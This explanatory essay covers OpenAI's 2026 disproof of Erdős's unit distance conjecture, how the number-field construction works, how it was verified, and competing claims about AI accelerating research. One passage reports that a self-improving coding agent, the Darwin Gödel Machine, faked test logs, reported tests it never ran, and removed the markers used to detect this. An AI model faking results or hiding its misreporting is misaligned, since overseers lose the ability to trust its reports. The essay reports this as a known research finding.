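# The unit distance disproof as evidence that AI is speeding up science

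## What did the OpenAI model prove, and who checked it?

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. This question in discrete geometry is called the unit distance problem. Erdős believed that the maximum grows only barely faster than n, and this unit distance conjecture stood for eighty years. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved it.

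OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through many kinds of problems at length rather than built for mathematics alone. It also called the solution autonomous, meaning that the model found the central argument from the problem statement without human hints. OpenAI presented the proof as a step towards more automated research in the sciences, including research on AI. Whether one proof in geometry can support such a broad claim depends first on what the model proved and how much of the work people did.

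### The problem and Erdős's grid

Five points form ten pairs, and at most seven of those pairs can be at distance 1. As the number of points, n, increases, the exact maximum soon becomes too hard to compute, so mathematicians study how fast it grows. They can prove a lower bound by finding an arrangement with many pairs at distance 1, but an upper bound needs an argument that covers every arrangement. Placing the points in a row, one unit apart, gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n, because each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

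Erdős found that a finer grid gives more unit distances, because diagonal distances can also equal 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives two examples. With spacing 1/5, a point 3 steps across and 4 steps up is at distance exactly 1, because 3² + 4² = 5², and each interior point has 12 neighbours at that distance. With spacing 1/√65 there are 16, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Points 8 steps across and 1 up, or 7 across and 4 up, are both at distance √65/√65 = 1. Swapping the two numbers and changing their signs gives eight neighbours from each sum.

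Points near the edge of the grid lose some of these neighbours, so a finer spacing produces more unit distances only when the grid is large enough. On a 16 × 16 grid, a spacing of 1/√65 gives 912 unit distances, fewer than the 976 given by the coarser spacing of 1/5.

The number of neighbours depends on prime factors. Suppose k is the product of t different primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Counting different orders and signs separately, k can be written as a sum of two squares in 4 × 2^t ways, so each interior point of a grid with spacing 1/√k has that many neighbours. For 65 = 5 × 13 that is 16, and for 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 it is 32. Each further prime doubles the count but also makes k larger, and the grid has to be wide enough to hold the circle, so n points leave room for roughly log n / log log n primes. The total number of unit distances is then n^(1+C/log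 log n) for a constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 because log log n, the logarithm taken twice, tends to infinity, though extremely slowly.

Erdős conjectured that this growth rate was the true one. He also stated the conjecture in a weaker form, that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for any quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. He could prove only a much weaker upper bound, of order n^(3/2). Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so no two points of the set can both be at distance 1 from the same three points, which limits the number of pairs. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the bound to order n^(4/3), which was still the best known in May 2026.

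Nobody has improved the n^(4/3) upper bound since, because a better bound would have to use some property that circles have and parabolas lack. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that n^(4/3) is the correct answer if one replaces the unit circle in the problem with a parabola.

The gap between the grid and the 1984 bound was wide, and most specialists expected the true maximum to be near the lower end. Nobody had improved on the grid in any essential way. Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had shown that for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane, the maximum is of order n log n at most, which fits the conjecture. Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and later $500, and by 1995 he had made clear that he would pay for a disproof as well as a proof. This history comes from Thomas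 Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems and is one of the nine outside mathematicians who wrote the proof's companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

### How the new construction works

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that there is a fixed number δ above 0 and infinitely many n for which some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1. Since δ does not shrink as n grows, both forms of the conjecture are false. The counterexample is an infinite family of point sets.

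The construction extends Erdős's grid, which is easiest to see by treating grid points as numbers. The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored into Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Since 65 = 5 × 13, multiplying one factor from each pair gives a neighbour for 65. The product (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, and (2 − i)(3 + 2i) is 8 + i. The other two choices give the mirror images 4 − 7i and 8 − i. Multiplying these four numbers by 1, i, −1 and −i produces all 16 neighbours. Each such prime offers a choice between two factors, so including another distinct one doubles the number of neighbours.

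Erdős got more choices by using more primes, which required a larger grid. The new construction keeps the same few primes and changes the number system so that they break into more and more factors.

These number systems are number fields. A number field contains the ordinary fractions, roots of some polynomial, and everything that arithmetic makes from them. For example, the numbers a + b√2, with a and b fractions, form a number field. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify an element, which is 2 in this example. Every number field has its own integers, and an ordinary prime may factor further among them. A prime splits completely in a field of degree f when it breaks into f different factors, the most possible.

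The model took a field L of degree f that is totally real, meaning that every way of embedding L in the complex numbers sends its elements to real numbers, and added i to obtain a larger field K. It fixed t ordinary primes, each leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4, that split completely in L. In K these primes break into tf pairs of factors, and complex conjugation (replacing i by −i) swaps the two members of each pair. Choosing one member from every pair gives 2^(tf) products. In the Gaussian integers, where f is 1, the number of products grows only if t does, but this construction keeps t fixed and lets f go to infinity.

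An element of K can be read as a complex number in several ways, just as the symbol √2 can stand for 1.414… or −1.414…. There are f ways if complex conjugates are counted as one. Listing these f values makes each element a point with f complex coordinates, and the integers of K become a lattice, a regular grid in a space of 2f real dimensions. In fields built like K, an element with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. The construction requires a great many of these elements, each of which is a step of length 1 in every coordinate.

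The 2^(tf) products supply them indirectly, because in a general number field the factors of a prime are ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to any single number. The ideals of K fall into a finite number h of classes, called the class number, and two ideals in the same class differ by multiplication by an actual number. Some class therefore contains at least 2^(tf)/h of the products. Comparing each product in that class with one fixed product gives a number α, and dividing α by its conjugate gives a number of absolute value 1. Different products give different numbers, and their denominators all divide one fixed whole number, so they all lie in one lattice.

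The gain survives only if the class number grows more slowly than 2^(tf). Class numbers are bounded in terms of the discriminant, a whole number that measures how large the cells of the field's lattice are. The discriminant can easily grow too fast along a sequence of fields of growing degree, so the proof has to control the root discriminant, which is the discriminant's size raised to the power 1/degree. If the root discriminant stays bounded along the sequence, the class number is at most H^f for some constant H.

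Sequences of this kind have been known since the 1960s, when Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields in which each field contains the one before and all have the same root discriminant. The symmetries of a tower form a group, described by generators (symmetries that combine to give all the others) and relations (equations that the generators satisfy). If the tower stops, the group is finite, and a finite group of the relevant type with d generators has more than d²/4 relations. So if the group has d²/4 relations or fewer, the tower goes on forever.

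The model exploited the room that this inequality leaves:

- It built a starting field of degree 3 from ℓ auxiliary primes. The tower above it has at least ℓ − 1 generators, and the relations outnumber the generators by at most a fixed constant.
- Forcing t chosen primes to split completely at every level adds 3t relations. With t about ℓ²/100 the total stays below d²/4 once ℓ is large, so the tower remains infinite.
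- The logarithm of H, which measures the loss to the class number, grows only like ℓ log ℓ. The gain from the primes is t log 2, which grows like ℓ². For large enough ℓ the gain wins.

The surplus is γ = t log 2 − log H. A level of degree f then has at least e^(γf) steps of length 1.

The proof then takes all points of the lattice, or of a suitably shifted copy, whose coordinates each lie in a disc of radius R. Adding one of the special steps pushes some points out of this region, and the loss compounds over the f coordinates. For large R, however, this reduces the average number of neighbours by at most a factor of e^(γf/2), so each point still has e^(γf/2) neighbours on average. Finally, the proof keeps only the first coordinate of each point, which gives an ordinary set of n points in the plane. No two points land on the same spot, because they differ by a nonzero element of a field, which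 cannot have a zero coordinate. Each neighbouring pair lands exactly 1 apart.

A packing argument shows that the number of points, n, is at most e^(Bf) for a constant B. The number of neighbours per point also grows exponentially in f, so it is at least a fixed power of n. Erdős's grid doesn't achieve this, because 2^t neighbours there require roughly t^t points. Tao explains in his post that Erdős held the degree fixed and let the number of primes go to infinity, while OpenAI's construction does the opposite.

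Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace the argument with ideal classes to work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and the towers with prescribed splitting to Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Mathematicians had already used lattices from such towers to design codes and pack spheres in high dimensions. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit for a problem about the flat plane, where nothing suggests using high-dimensional space.

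OpenAI also published *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary, rather than the raw record, of how the model came to the idea. It begins with a search for loopholes in the wording and for easy ways to improve on the grid, such as placing many copies side by side. Other arrangements follow, but projecting a high-dimensional cube to the plane gives only about n log n pairs, and the roots of unity (evenly spaced points on the unit circle) also fall short of the grid. The approach changes with the observation that the coordinates of the best arrangements can always be algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree. The summary then treats that degree as a possible source of counterexamples and continues, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

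### How large the gain is

The model's proof gives no value for δ. Alon and colleagues gave the first one while simplifying the argument. Will Sawin, one of the nine, had noticed after reading the proof that a single splitting prime is enough if one also uses high powers of its factors. Their version uses the prime 101 and a tower built from the six primes 3 to 17, which gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. With δ that small, and ignoring constants, the average number of neighbours reaches 2 only when n has more than 10^36 digits.

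In *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, Sawin (2026) then sharpened every step and reached a lower bound of n^1.014114. Much of the improvement came from no longer requiring the chosen primes to split completely. Small primes rarely split completely in these fields, and large ones force large point sets. Sawin's version allows primes that split only partly, so it can use 22 primes starting from 2. It also replaces the class number with a smaller quantity that has a better bound.

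Even this gain grows slowly. Ignoring constants, n^0.014 reaches 2 only near n = 3 × 10^21. The constant C in the exponent of Erdős's grid can be as close as one likes to log 2, about 0.69, so the grid's exponent exceeds 1 by roughly 0.69/log log n. That excess falls below 0.014 only when n has more than 10^21 digits. At sizes that anyone can draw, the grid has more unit distances. Understanding AI shows a pattern of 1,345 points, made in a similar way to the new construction, with 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. The new arrangements have no practical use, but they show that Erdős's conjecture is false.

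These results do not settle the growth rate. After Sawin's paper, the true exponent could still be anything from 1.014 to 4/3. Others have since raised the lower bound, but a wide gap remains. Sawin also showed that this argument, in its present form, cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, whichever fields it uses. If the true exponent is close to 4/3, proving it will require a different argument.

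### Who did what

People at OpenAI chose to test whether the model could contribute to research by running it on a collection of Erdős problems, which included the unit distance problem. An AI system wrote the prompt, which OpenAI prints in full. It asks for a complete proof or disproof and rules out partial progress, so it gave no hint that the conjecture was false. The prompt required a disproof only to beat n^(1+C/log log n) for every constant C, but the model proved a stronger result, a gain by a fixed power of n.

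Lijie Chen, a researcher at OpenAI, ran the model. Aaronson (2026), who once had Chen as a student, wrote a week later that the process seemed to have been one-shot, meaning that Chen gave the model the problem and it returned an argument several pages long. People at OpenAI began to study the argument closely only after an AI grading pipeline had rated it very likely correct. Sawin says that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified that it was right.

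Outsiders received an edited version of the model's answer. According to a footnote in the paper by Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then refined the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's own paper is a further, human-edited version with reorganised proofs and added references. It also reproduces the model's original answer word for word, as it stood before any grading or rewriting, so readers can check whether the editors supplied the central idea. The original answer is terse, at about three pages, and already contains the whole chain of reasoning from the field of degree 3 to the projection onto the plane.

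The outside check began with specialists in number theory, including Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom Sellke and Sawhney approached because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich towers. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes Litt as consulted by the company but not involved with it. He was quickly convinced. The nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper did not all examine the proof to the same depth. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote there that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment. But together they wrote out a complete proof of their own, shorter and somewhat more general, and Sawin's paper then went through each step again with explicit numbers. An error in the original would have had to survive both reconstructions. Victor Wang, another of the nine, said the verification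 went smoothly partly because the argument was short, since readers may be less willing to check the details of a longer one.

Human readers did all of this checking. The alternative is Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* stated the theorem in Lean only afterwards, as a problem for others to formalise.

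In its statement on the use of AI, OpenAI says that the problem "was solved in a completely automated fashion". The claim covers only the work from the prompt to a correct proof. People selected the problems, decided that this answer deserved attention, confirmed it, connected it to earlier research, and worked out how large the gain is. Their work doesn't conflict with the claim, because it didn't contribute to finding the argument.

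In *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, William Gasarch reports that the writer Gary Marcus regards the proof as AI-assisted, not AI-generated. Gasarch thinks there may be a continuum between the two, but sides with "AI-generated" because he trusts Alon and the other authors. The outside mathematicians came in after the proof existed, so they could establish that it was correct but, like everyone else, had to rely on OpenAI's word that the model received no hints along the way. Some readers of Gasarch's post suspected that staff had tuned the system or rewritten the prompt until it worked. They offered no evidence, and the published prompt and answer show no sign of guidance.

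"One shot" means that the model produced the proof in a single answer, without a conversation. It does not indicate how many other answers the model produced to this problem or to the others in the collection.

The paper names OpenAI as its only author. When a reader of Gasarch's post objected, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the result belonged to the whole company because so much work goes into creating a model that can produce it. He said it would be "simply inappropriate" to single out the people at the end of the process.

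## What did OpenAI, Sam Altman and MIRI say the result showed?

OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and several of its researchers posted about the result that day. Two days later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, published a memo titled *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities*. OpenAI and MIRI both took the proof as a sign that AI would soon do much of the work of research, but they disagreed about whether that would be good.

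### OpenAI's claims about other sciences

OpenAI said the model could hold a complicated argument together, link ideas from distant fields, and produce work that stands up to expert checking. The company called these "useful abilities in biology, physics, materials science, engineering, and medicine" and part of its "longer-term path toward more automated research", by which it meant systems that help scientists and engineers explore more ideas and take on harder questions. It also wrote that AI would soon have a serious part in the creative side of research, "and most importantly AI research itself".

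The proof shows all three abilities, but only in mathematics. OpenAI said mathematics is a clear test of reasoning because the problems are precise, people can check a proposed proof, and a long argument works only if every part holds. These features make the result easy to trust, but much research in biology and medicine lacks them. A biologist can have a coherent explanation of a disease and still not know whether it is true until someone runs the experiments.

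OpenAI's claims also differ in strength. Few people would deny that coherent reasoning is useful in medicine, but that isn't enough to estimate how much faster medicine would advance. The claim that AI will soon take a serious role in AI research is much stronger. OpenAI gave no separate evidence for it, and the announcement doesn't describe any AI research that the model had done.

OpenAI did limit its forecast. "Expertise becomes more valuable, not less," it wrote, because people would still choose which problems matter, interpret the results and decide what to pursue next. The disproof followed this pattern, since people at OpenAI picked the collection of problems and outside mathematicians explained what the answer meant. But one case cannot show that the pattern will last, and OpenAI had already automated some of the work around the proof by using one AI system to write the prompt and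 another to grade the answer.

The outside mathematicians OpenAI quoted in its announcement made narrower claims. Thomas Bloom expected "similar successes in many other areas of mathematics" in the coming months and years, as AI finds unexpected connections between fields. The number theorist Arul Shankar said that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. OpenAI itself extended the claims to medicine and AI research, which neither mathematician mentioned in these comments.

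OpenAI again stressed on social media that the model was general-purpose, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI GPT-next disproves 80 year old Erdős planar unit distance problem* (2026), a newsletter's digest of the day's posts. The company also said that the result pointed to stronger long-horizon reasoning (reasoning over many steps) for science broadly. The newsletter's writers also saw hope that this kind of reasoning "will generalize beyond math", because the proof came from a general language model and not from a dedicated system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof.

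OpenAI had a financial reason to encourage that hope. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 21, 2026* (2026), a newsletter issue published the day after the announcement, reported that the company was about to file, possibly within days, for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, a blog post by a working mathematician, also pointed out the timing. Investors would pay far more for a company about to automate research than for one selling a good chatbot. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had also solicited the experts' commentary. None of this casts doubt on the proof, which mathematicians can check for themselves. The company's interest matters more for the forecasts, because nobody could check them in May.

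### Altman's forecasts and Brown's comparison

Altman's post on 20 May was more reserved than the announcement. The Innermost Loop quotes him as calling the result "a kinda big milestone" and mentioning "complicated feelings". But Latent Space lists him among the people who extrapolated from the result that day to faster gains in mathematics and formal science.

He had held this view for at least a year. In June 2025 Altman published an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, arguing that the arrival of superhuman AI had begun and would feel gradual. According to Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, Altman's main predictions were that people "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" in 2026 and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world.

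In the essay, Altman also explained why progress would speed up. He wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI. If researchers could use AI to do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", they would also build better AI sooner, which would speed up research again. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The full version would be an AI system that rewrites its own code without people. By November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make small scientific discoveries by 2026 and major breakthroughs by 2028, according to Business Today's *'We've crossed a major threshold'* (2025).

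The disproof fits the forecast for 2026, since most people would call its central idea a novel insight. It may even have beaten the November timetable, because solving a problem that OpenAI describes as central to a subfield of mathematics is more than a small discovery. Altman deserves some credit for this, but it doesn't fully extend to his other predictions, which could be wrong even if this one was right. A model can produce a novel insight in 2026 without anyone doing a decade's research in a year. The claim that scientists had become two or three times more productive came from the scientists' own impressions, and a proof in geometry cannot confirm it.

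In 2025, Kahn cited programming research that supported Altman. His example was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that the AI researcher Jeff Clune developed with a team from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The agent reads the logs of its performance on a coding test, proposes one change to its own code, makes the change and retakes the test. An archive keeps every version that still works, including those that score lower than the version they came from, so that the process can return to an older version and change it in a different way. After 80 generations its score on SWE-Bench, a test of software tasks, had risen from 20% to 50%.

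This evidence bears on AI research more directly than the disproof does, although it covers only a small part of the work. It also exposed a problem with automatic scoring. The agent sometimes reported tests it had never run and faked their logs. When the researchers rewarded it for making fewer false reports, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect those reports. A model that improves by raising a score can raise it without getting better at the task, whereas mathematicians read the unit distance proof line by line.

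Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier the best models had only reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That contest is for school students, and its problems have known solutions that a strong competitor can find in a few hours. The unit distance conjecture had stood for eighty years. Latent Space points out that general-purpose language models produced both the olympiad result and the disproof, so the comparison is reasonably fair in that respect.

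Brown's comparison is the best evidence in these statements that the models were improving fast, but it compares a measure of reliability with a measure of the best a model can do. A gold medal requires solving most of a fixed set of problems, while the disproof was one success from a larger collection. Brown also said that OpenAI had not pushed the model to its limit and intended to release it to the public eventually. If so, the same model might achieve more, but he was describing his employer's future product.

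Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, drew a more limited conclusion. The Innermost Loop reports that she brought forward to 2032 her median estimate of when most of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, will be solved. She was predicting further progress in hard mathematics from a success in the same field, so she did not need to assume anything about laboratories or AI companies.

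OpenAI soon made its claim about AI research part of its plans. On 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI research done by AI would become "the determining factor of the pace of progress" within a few years. They listed the goal of an automated AI researcher before that of accelerating science and the economy. March 2028 was a target date for AI to do a significant share of the research. They also gave a safety reason for automating it. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is itself hard research, and they thought people would need AI's help to make enough progress. They said that handing everything over to AI would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

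By July, Altman was saying that the world was already "in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who disagreed. Jackson said that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, which it was not doing. He and Altman were partly using the word differently. In Altman's version, the change begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. Almost any new ability can therefore count as a sign of it, and no single result, including a proof, could show that he was wrong.

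### MIRI's warning

Much like OpenAI, MIRI began by noting that the proof was new, that prominent mathematicians had verified it, and that a model not specialised in mathematics had found it. MIRI concluded that AI systems can now carry out long, original chains of reasoning on difficult problems. It saw the proof as one example of a wider trend towards AI that solves problems by itself.

MIRI then gave its own reason for expecting AI research to follow. It argued that AI agents do best where people or programs can easily check the output, as in mathematics and computer security. Its security example was Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that had found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. It added that "AI research is also a field with many easily verifiable outputs" and that the leading companies already use this to work faster. MIRI warned that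 OpenAI and Anthropic intended to improve future models in this way with minimal human oversight, and that each cited the need to beat its rivals as a reason to hurry. It ended by calling for international restrictions.

OpenAI argued that other sciences need the same abilities as mathematics, while MIRI argued that AI research offers the same easy checking. Programmers can test code in minutes, but a theory about a disease may take years to test, however good the reasoning behind it. If easy checking matters most, AI should transform AI research well before it transforms medicine, but if reasoning ability is enough, both fields should benefit at about the same time. The unit distance result doesn't show which argument is right, because the problem demanded strong reasoning and also had an answer that experts could check.

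MIRI's evidence about AI research comes largely from the companies it criticises. MIRI writes that senior researchers claim they make only high-level decisions and leave most of the coding to AI. It supports this with a post by Altman about OpenAI's targets, a discussion at the World Economic Forum and an OpenAI product announcement. These sources show what the companies intended and what their staff reported, but they don't measure how much faster the research went.

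MIRI's warning needs more support, because even if AI came to do most AI research, people wouldn't necessarily lose control of the resulting systems. MIRI writes that many leading experts believe the race "ends with human extinction", citing the Center for AI Safety's short public statement of 2023. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which is weaker than predicting extinction. They signed the statement three years before the disproof, so the case for danger rests on older arguments about control.

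OpenAI and MIRI agree about the proof despite wanting very different policies, but they are not independent sources. MIRI took most of its facts about the model from OpenAI, and both gain when readers believe that the disproof is a sign of much larger changes. MIRI had warned about superhuman AI for many years, and its case for restrictions becomes more urgent if AI is about to automate AI research. That would also make OpenAI's business more valuable.

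By December, Altman had moved closer to MIRI on the danger. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports on a podcast released on 6 December, in which Altman said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that there should be "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go". These statements ran against OpenAI's commercial interest in moving quickly, so they are harder to dismiss as promotion than his earlier forecasts. They are still evidence of what Altman believed about the risk, and the unit distance proof adds little to that evidence.

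### The argument they share

Neither OpenAI nor MIRI set out its reasoning as a formal argument. Put in order, the steps that they have in common are these:

1. The model found the proof by itself, without human hints.
2. The model was not specialised in mathematics or built for this problem.
3. The ability that produced the proof is a general one, which the model can also use outside mathematics.
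4. Other research, including research on AI, is similar enough to mathematics for this ability to do much of the work there.
5. Therefore AI will speed up research, or automate it.

The proof is most directly relevant to whether the model worked alone, because the model's original answer already contains the central idea. The only part readers must take on OpenAI's word is that the model received no hints.

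Nobody can tell from a proof how the model that wrote it was trained, so OpenAI is the only source for the claim that this model was not specialised. The company also says it did not aim the model at the unit distance problem or give it a scaffold, a surrounding program that directs the search for a proof. These claims leave open how much mathematics the training included, since a model can learn many subjects and still get far more practice in some than in others.

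The step from a general-purpose model to a general ability is the weakest part of the argument that concerns the model itself. "General-purpose" describes the range of tasks for which a company builds a model, and it does not follow that the model is equally good at all of them. Suppose that one person thinks the model's research ability extends to many sciences, and another thinks that it is confined to mathematics. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the proof on the odds between these two views:

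new odds = old odds × (chance of the proof if the ability is broad) / (chance of the proof if it is confined to mathematics)

Both people would expect the model to do well in mathematics, so they would give the result similar chances, and it hardly changes the odds between their views. If the training was general, the odds should shift a little towards the broad view, because training that produced one research skill may have produced others. Shifting them much further would require testing the model on research outside mathematics.

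The proof is strong evidence against a third view, that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out and cannot produce an original research-level argument. Anyone who rejected OpenAI's forecast for that reason now needs a different reason. The proof makes the forecast more credible, though it doesn't show how far this ability extends.

The proof contains no facts about laboratories, hospitals or AI companies, so it can't show whether other research is similar enough to mathematics. Some early evidence suggested that it is not. In the same issue, Latent Space covered InferenceBench, which tests how well AI agents can make AI models run more efficiently. The agents of May 2026 did worse than a simple method that only tunes the settings. Their results were easy to check, because speed is easy to measure, but that was not enough for them to succeed.

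Even if all four premises are true, they are not enough to support the conclusion. Scientific acceleration is a rise in the rate at which a field gains results or understanding, and one proof cannot establish a rate. How much the rate rises also depends on which part of the work takes the most time. Altman acknowledged this in December. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026) reports his view that AI could help scientists achieve in a year what would otherwise take 100 to 1,000 years, though computing power and institutions would limit them. He said a drug candidate that AI discovered within weeks would still face trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval.

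Suppose that finding a drug takes two years, and that testing and approving it takes another eight. If AI made the search about fifty times faster, cutting it to two weeks, patients would get the drug after about eight years instead of ten. The whole process would be only about 1.25 times faster. Researchers could test more candidates at once, but only if hospitals and regulators could handle more trials.

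AI could speed up a field by doing one slow step while people did the rest. To automate the field, it would also have to choose the problems and interpret the results, which OpenAI said people would still do. The disproof gives the most reason to expect a change soon in mathematics, because a reader or a computer can check a new proof without a clinical trial.

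## Was this the first AI result in mathematics that was impressive in itself?

AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics before May 2026, so the people who called the unit distance disproof a first each added a condition. How defensible the claim is depends on the condition.

### Three versions of the claim

OpenAI wrote that AI had for the first time autonomously solved "a prominent open problem, central to a subfield of mathematics". This claim depends on how important the problem was and whether the AI found the argument itself. Timothy Gowers made nearly the same claim in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, though he called the problem famous "in my mathematical circles at least".

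Daniel Litt called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator". A leading indicator here is a result that matters mainly because it suggests what AI will do later, such as a solution to a problem few people cared about. Litt told Scientific American that the disproof was "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". His judgment was a matter of personal taste, and he wrote in the companion paper that the subject was far from his expertise.

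Gowers also wrote that if a person had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". No earlier AI-generated proof, he wrote, had come close. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, would have accepted it for any journal. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that many mathematicians agree, because the method was so new. Journal acceptance is a fair standard because editors apply it to people too, but they look for surprise and importance as well as difficulty, and a short proof can be both surprising and important.

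These people gave their verdicts after they knew about the disproof, but two assessments made before it are free of hindsight. On 16 April, Thomas Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems, and the unit distance problem was the only one from discrete geometry. He wrote the list because AI had solved some much easier Erdős problems, and some people had concluded that all Erdős problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, a survey of the field, reported that some AI results were as good as those in professional journals, but that "no single new result is a world-beating breakthrough".

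### The record before May 2026

The strongest precedent against OpenAI's claim dates from 1996, when William McCune's program EQP solved the Robbins problem, which had been open since the 1930s. The problem asks whether three short equations imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. EQP found the proof by searching through consequences of the equations. Liu puts it in a different class from recent AI because it followed fixed rules, so a person with enough time could have carried out the same search. Someone who cares only about whether a machine found the proof might still count EQP's result. OpenAI's claim would then depend on the unit distance problem being more prominent, and Noga Alon's comment supports that. He thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had worked on the problem.

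The record for language models began badly in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that people had already published, according to a report quoted on Slashdot. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil took it down. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but people had done all the mathematics.

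AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, produced new mathematics. It uses a language model to write programs that construct mathematical objects, scores the objects, and keeps altering the programs that score best. Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems and published the results in November 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any of these results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two. But people had to express each problem as a score that a program could improve, and then turn the output into usable mathematics.

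AlphaEvolve also led to a discovery that mathematicians found exciting for its own sake. In October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians were using AlphaEvolve to look for complicated structures among the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. Ellenberg noticed that its program shrank from about fifty lines to five when the number of cards was a power of 2. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for cubes, but when the group studied the short program, they recognized large, high-dimensional cubes that specialists had overlooked for fifty years.

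That same month Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on a question that had been open since 1983. The question was whether Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles there or can overshoot for ever. ChatGPT kept giving wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. He thought the result was good enough for a top optimisation journal even if AI had not been involved, but he had checked the proofs and guided much of the work himself.

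Autonomous solutions to Erdős problems followed in the new year. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price gave batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas Day Barreto announced a solution to problem 333, but within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, checked the argument in Lean. The model found the proof, though people chose the problem and worded the prompt to make the problem seem easier than it was. According to Liu, the problem was minor and could be solved with known methods.

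In a wider search, Google DeepMind researchers reported in January that they had run their Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's website. It found four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. Most of the output was wrong or missed the point, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that only 13 of 200 graded answers (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include the old solutions and some of the listed problems weren't really open. Aletheia, the Gemini-based agent that found the four new solutions, also produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. Litt, who works in that field, still described AI's impact on it as "minimal" in May.

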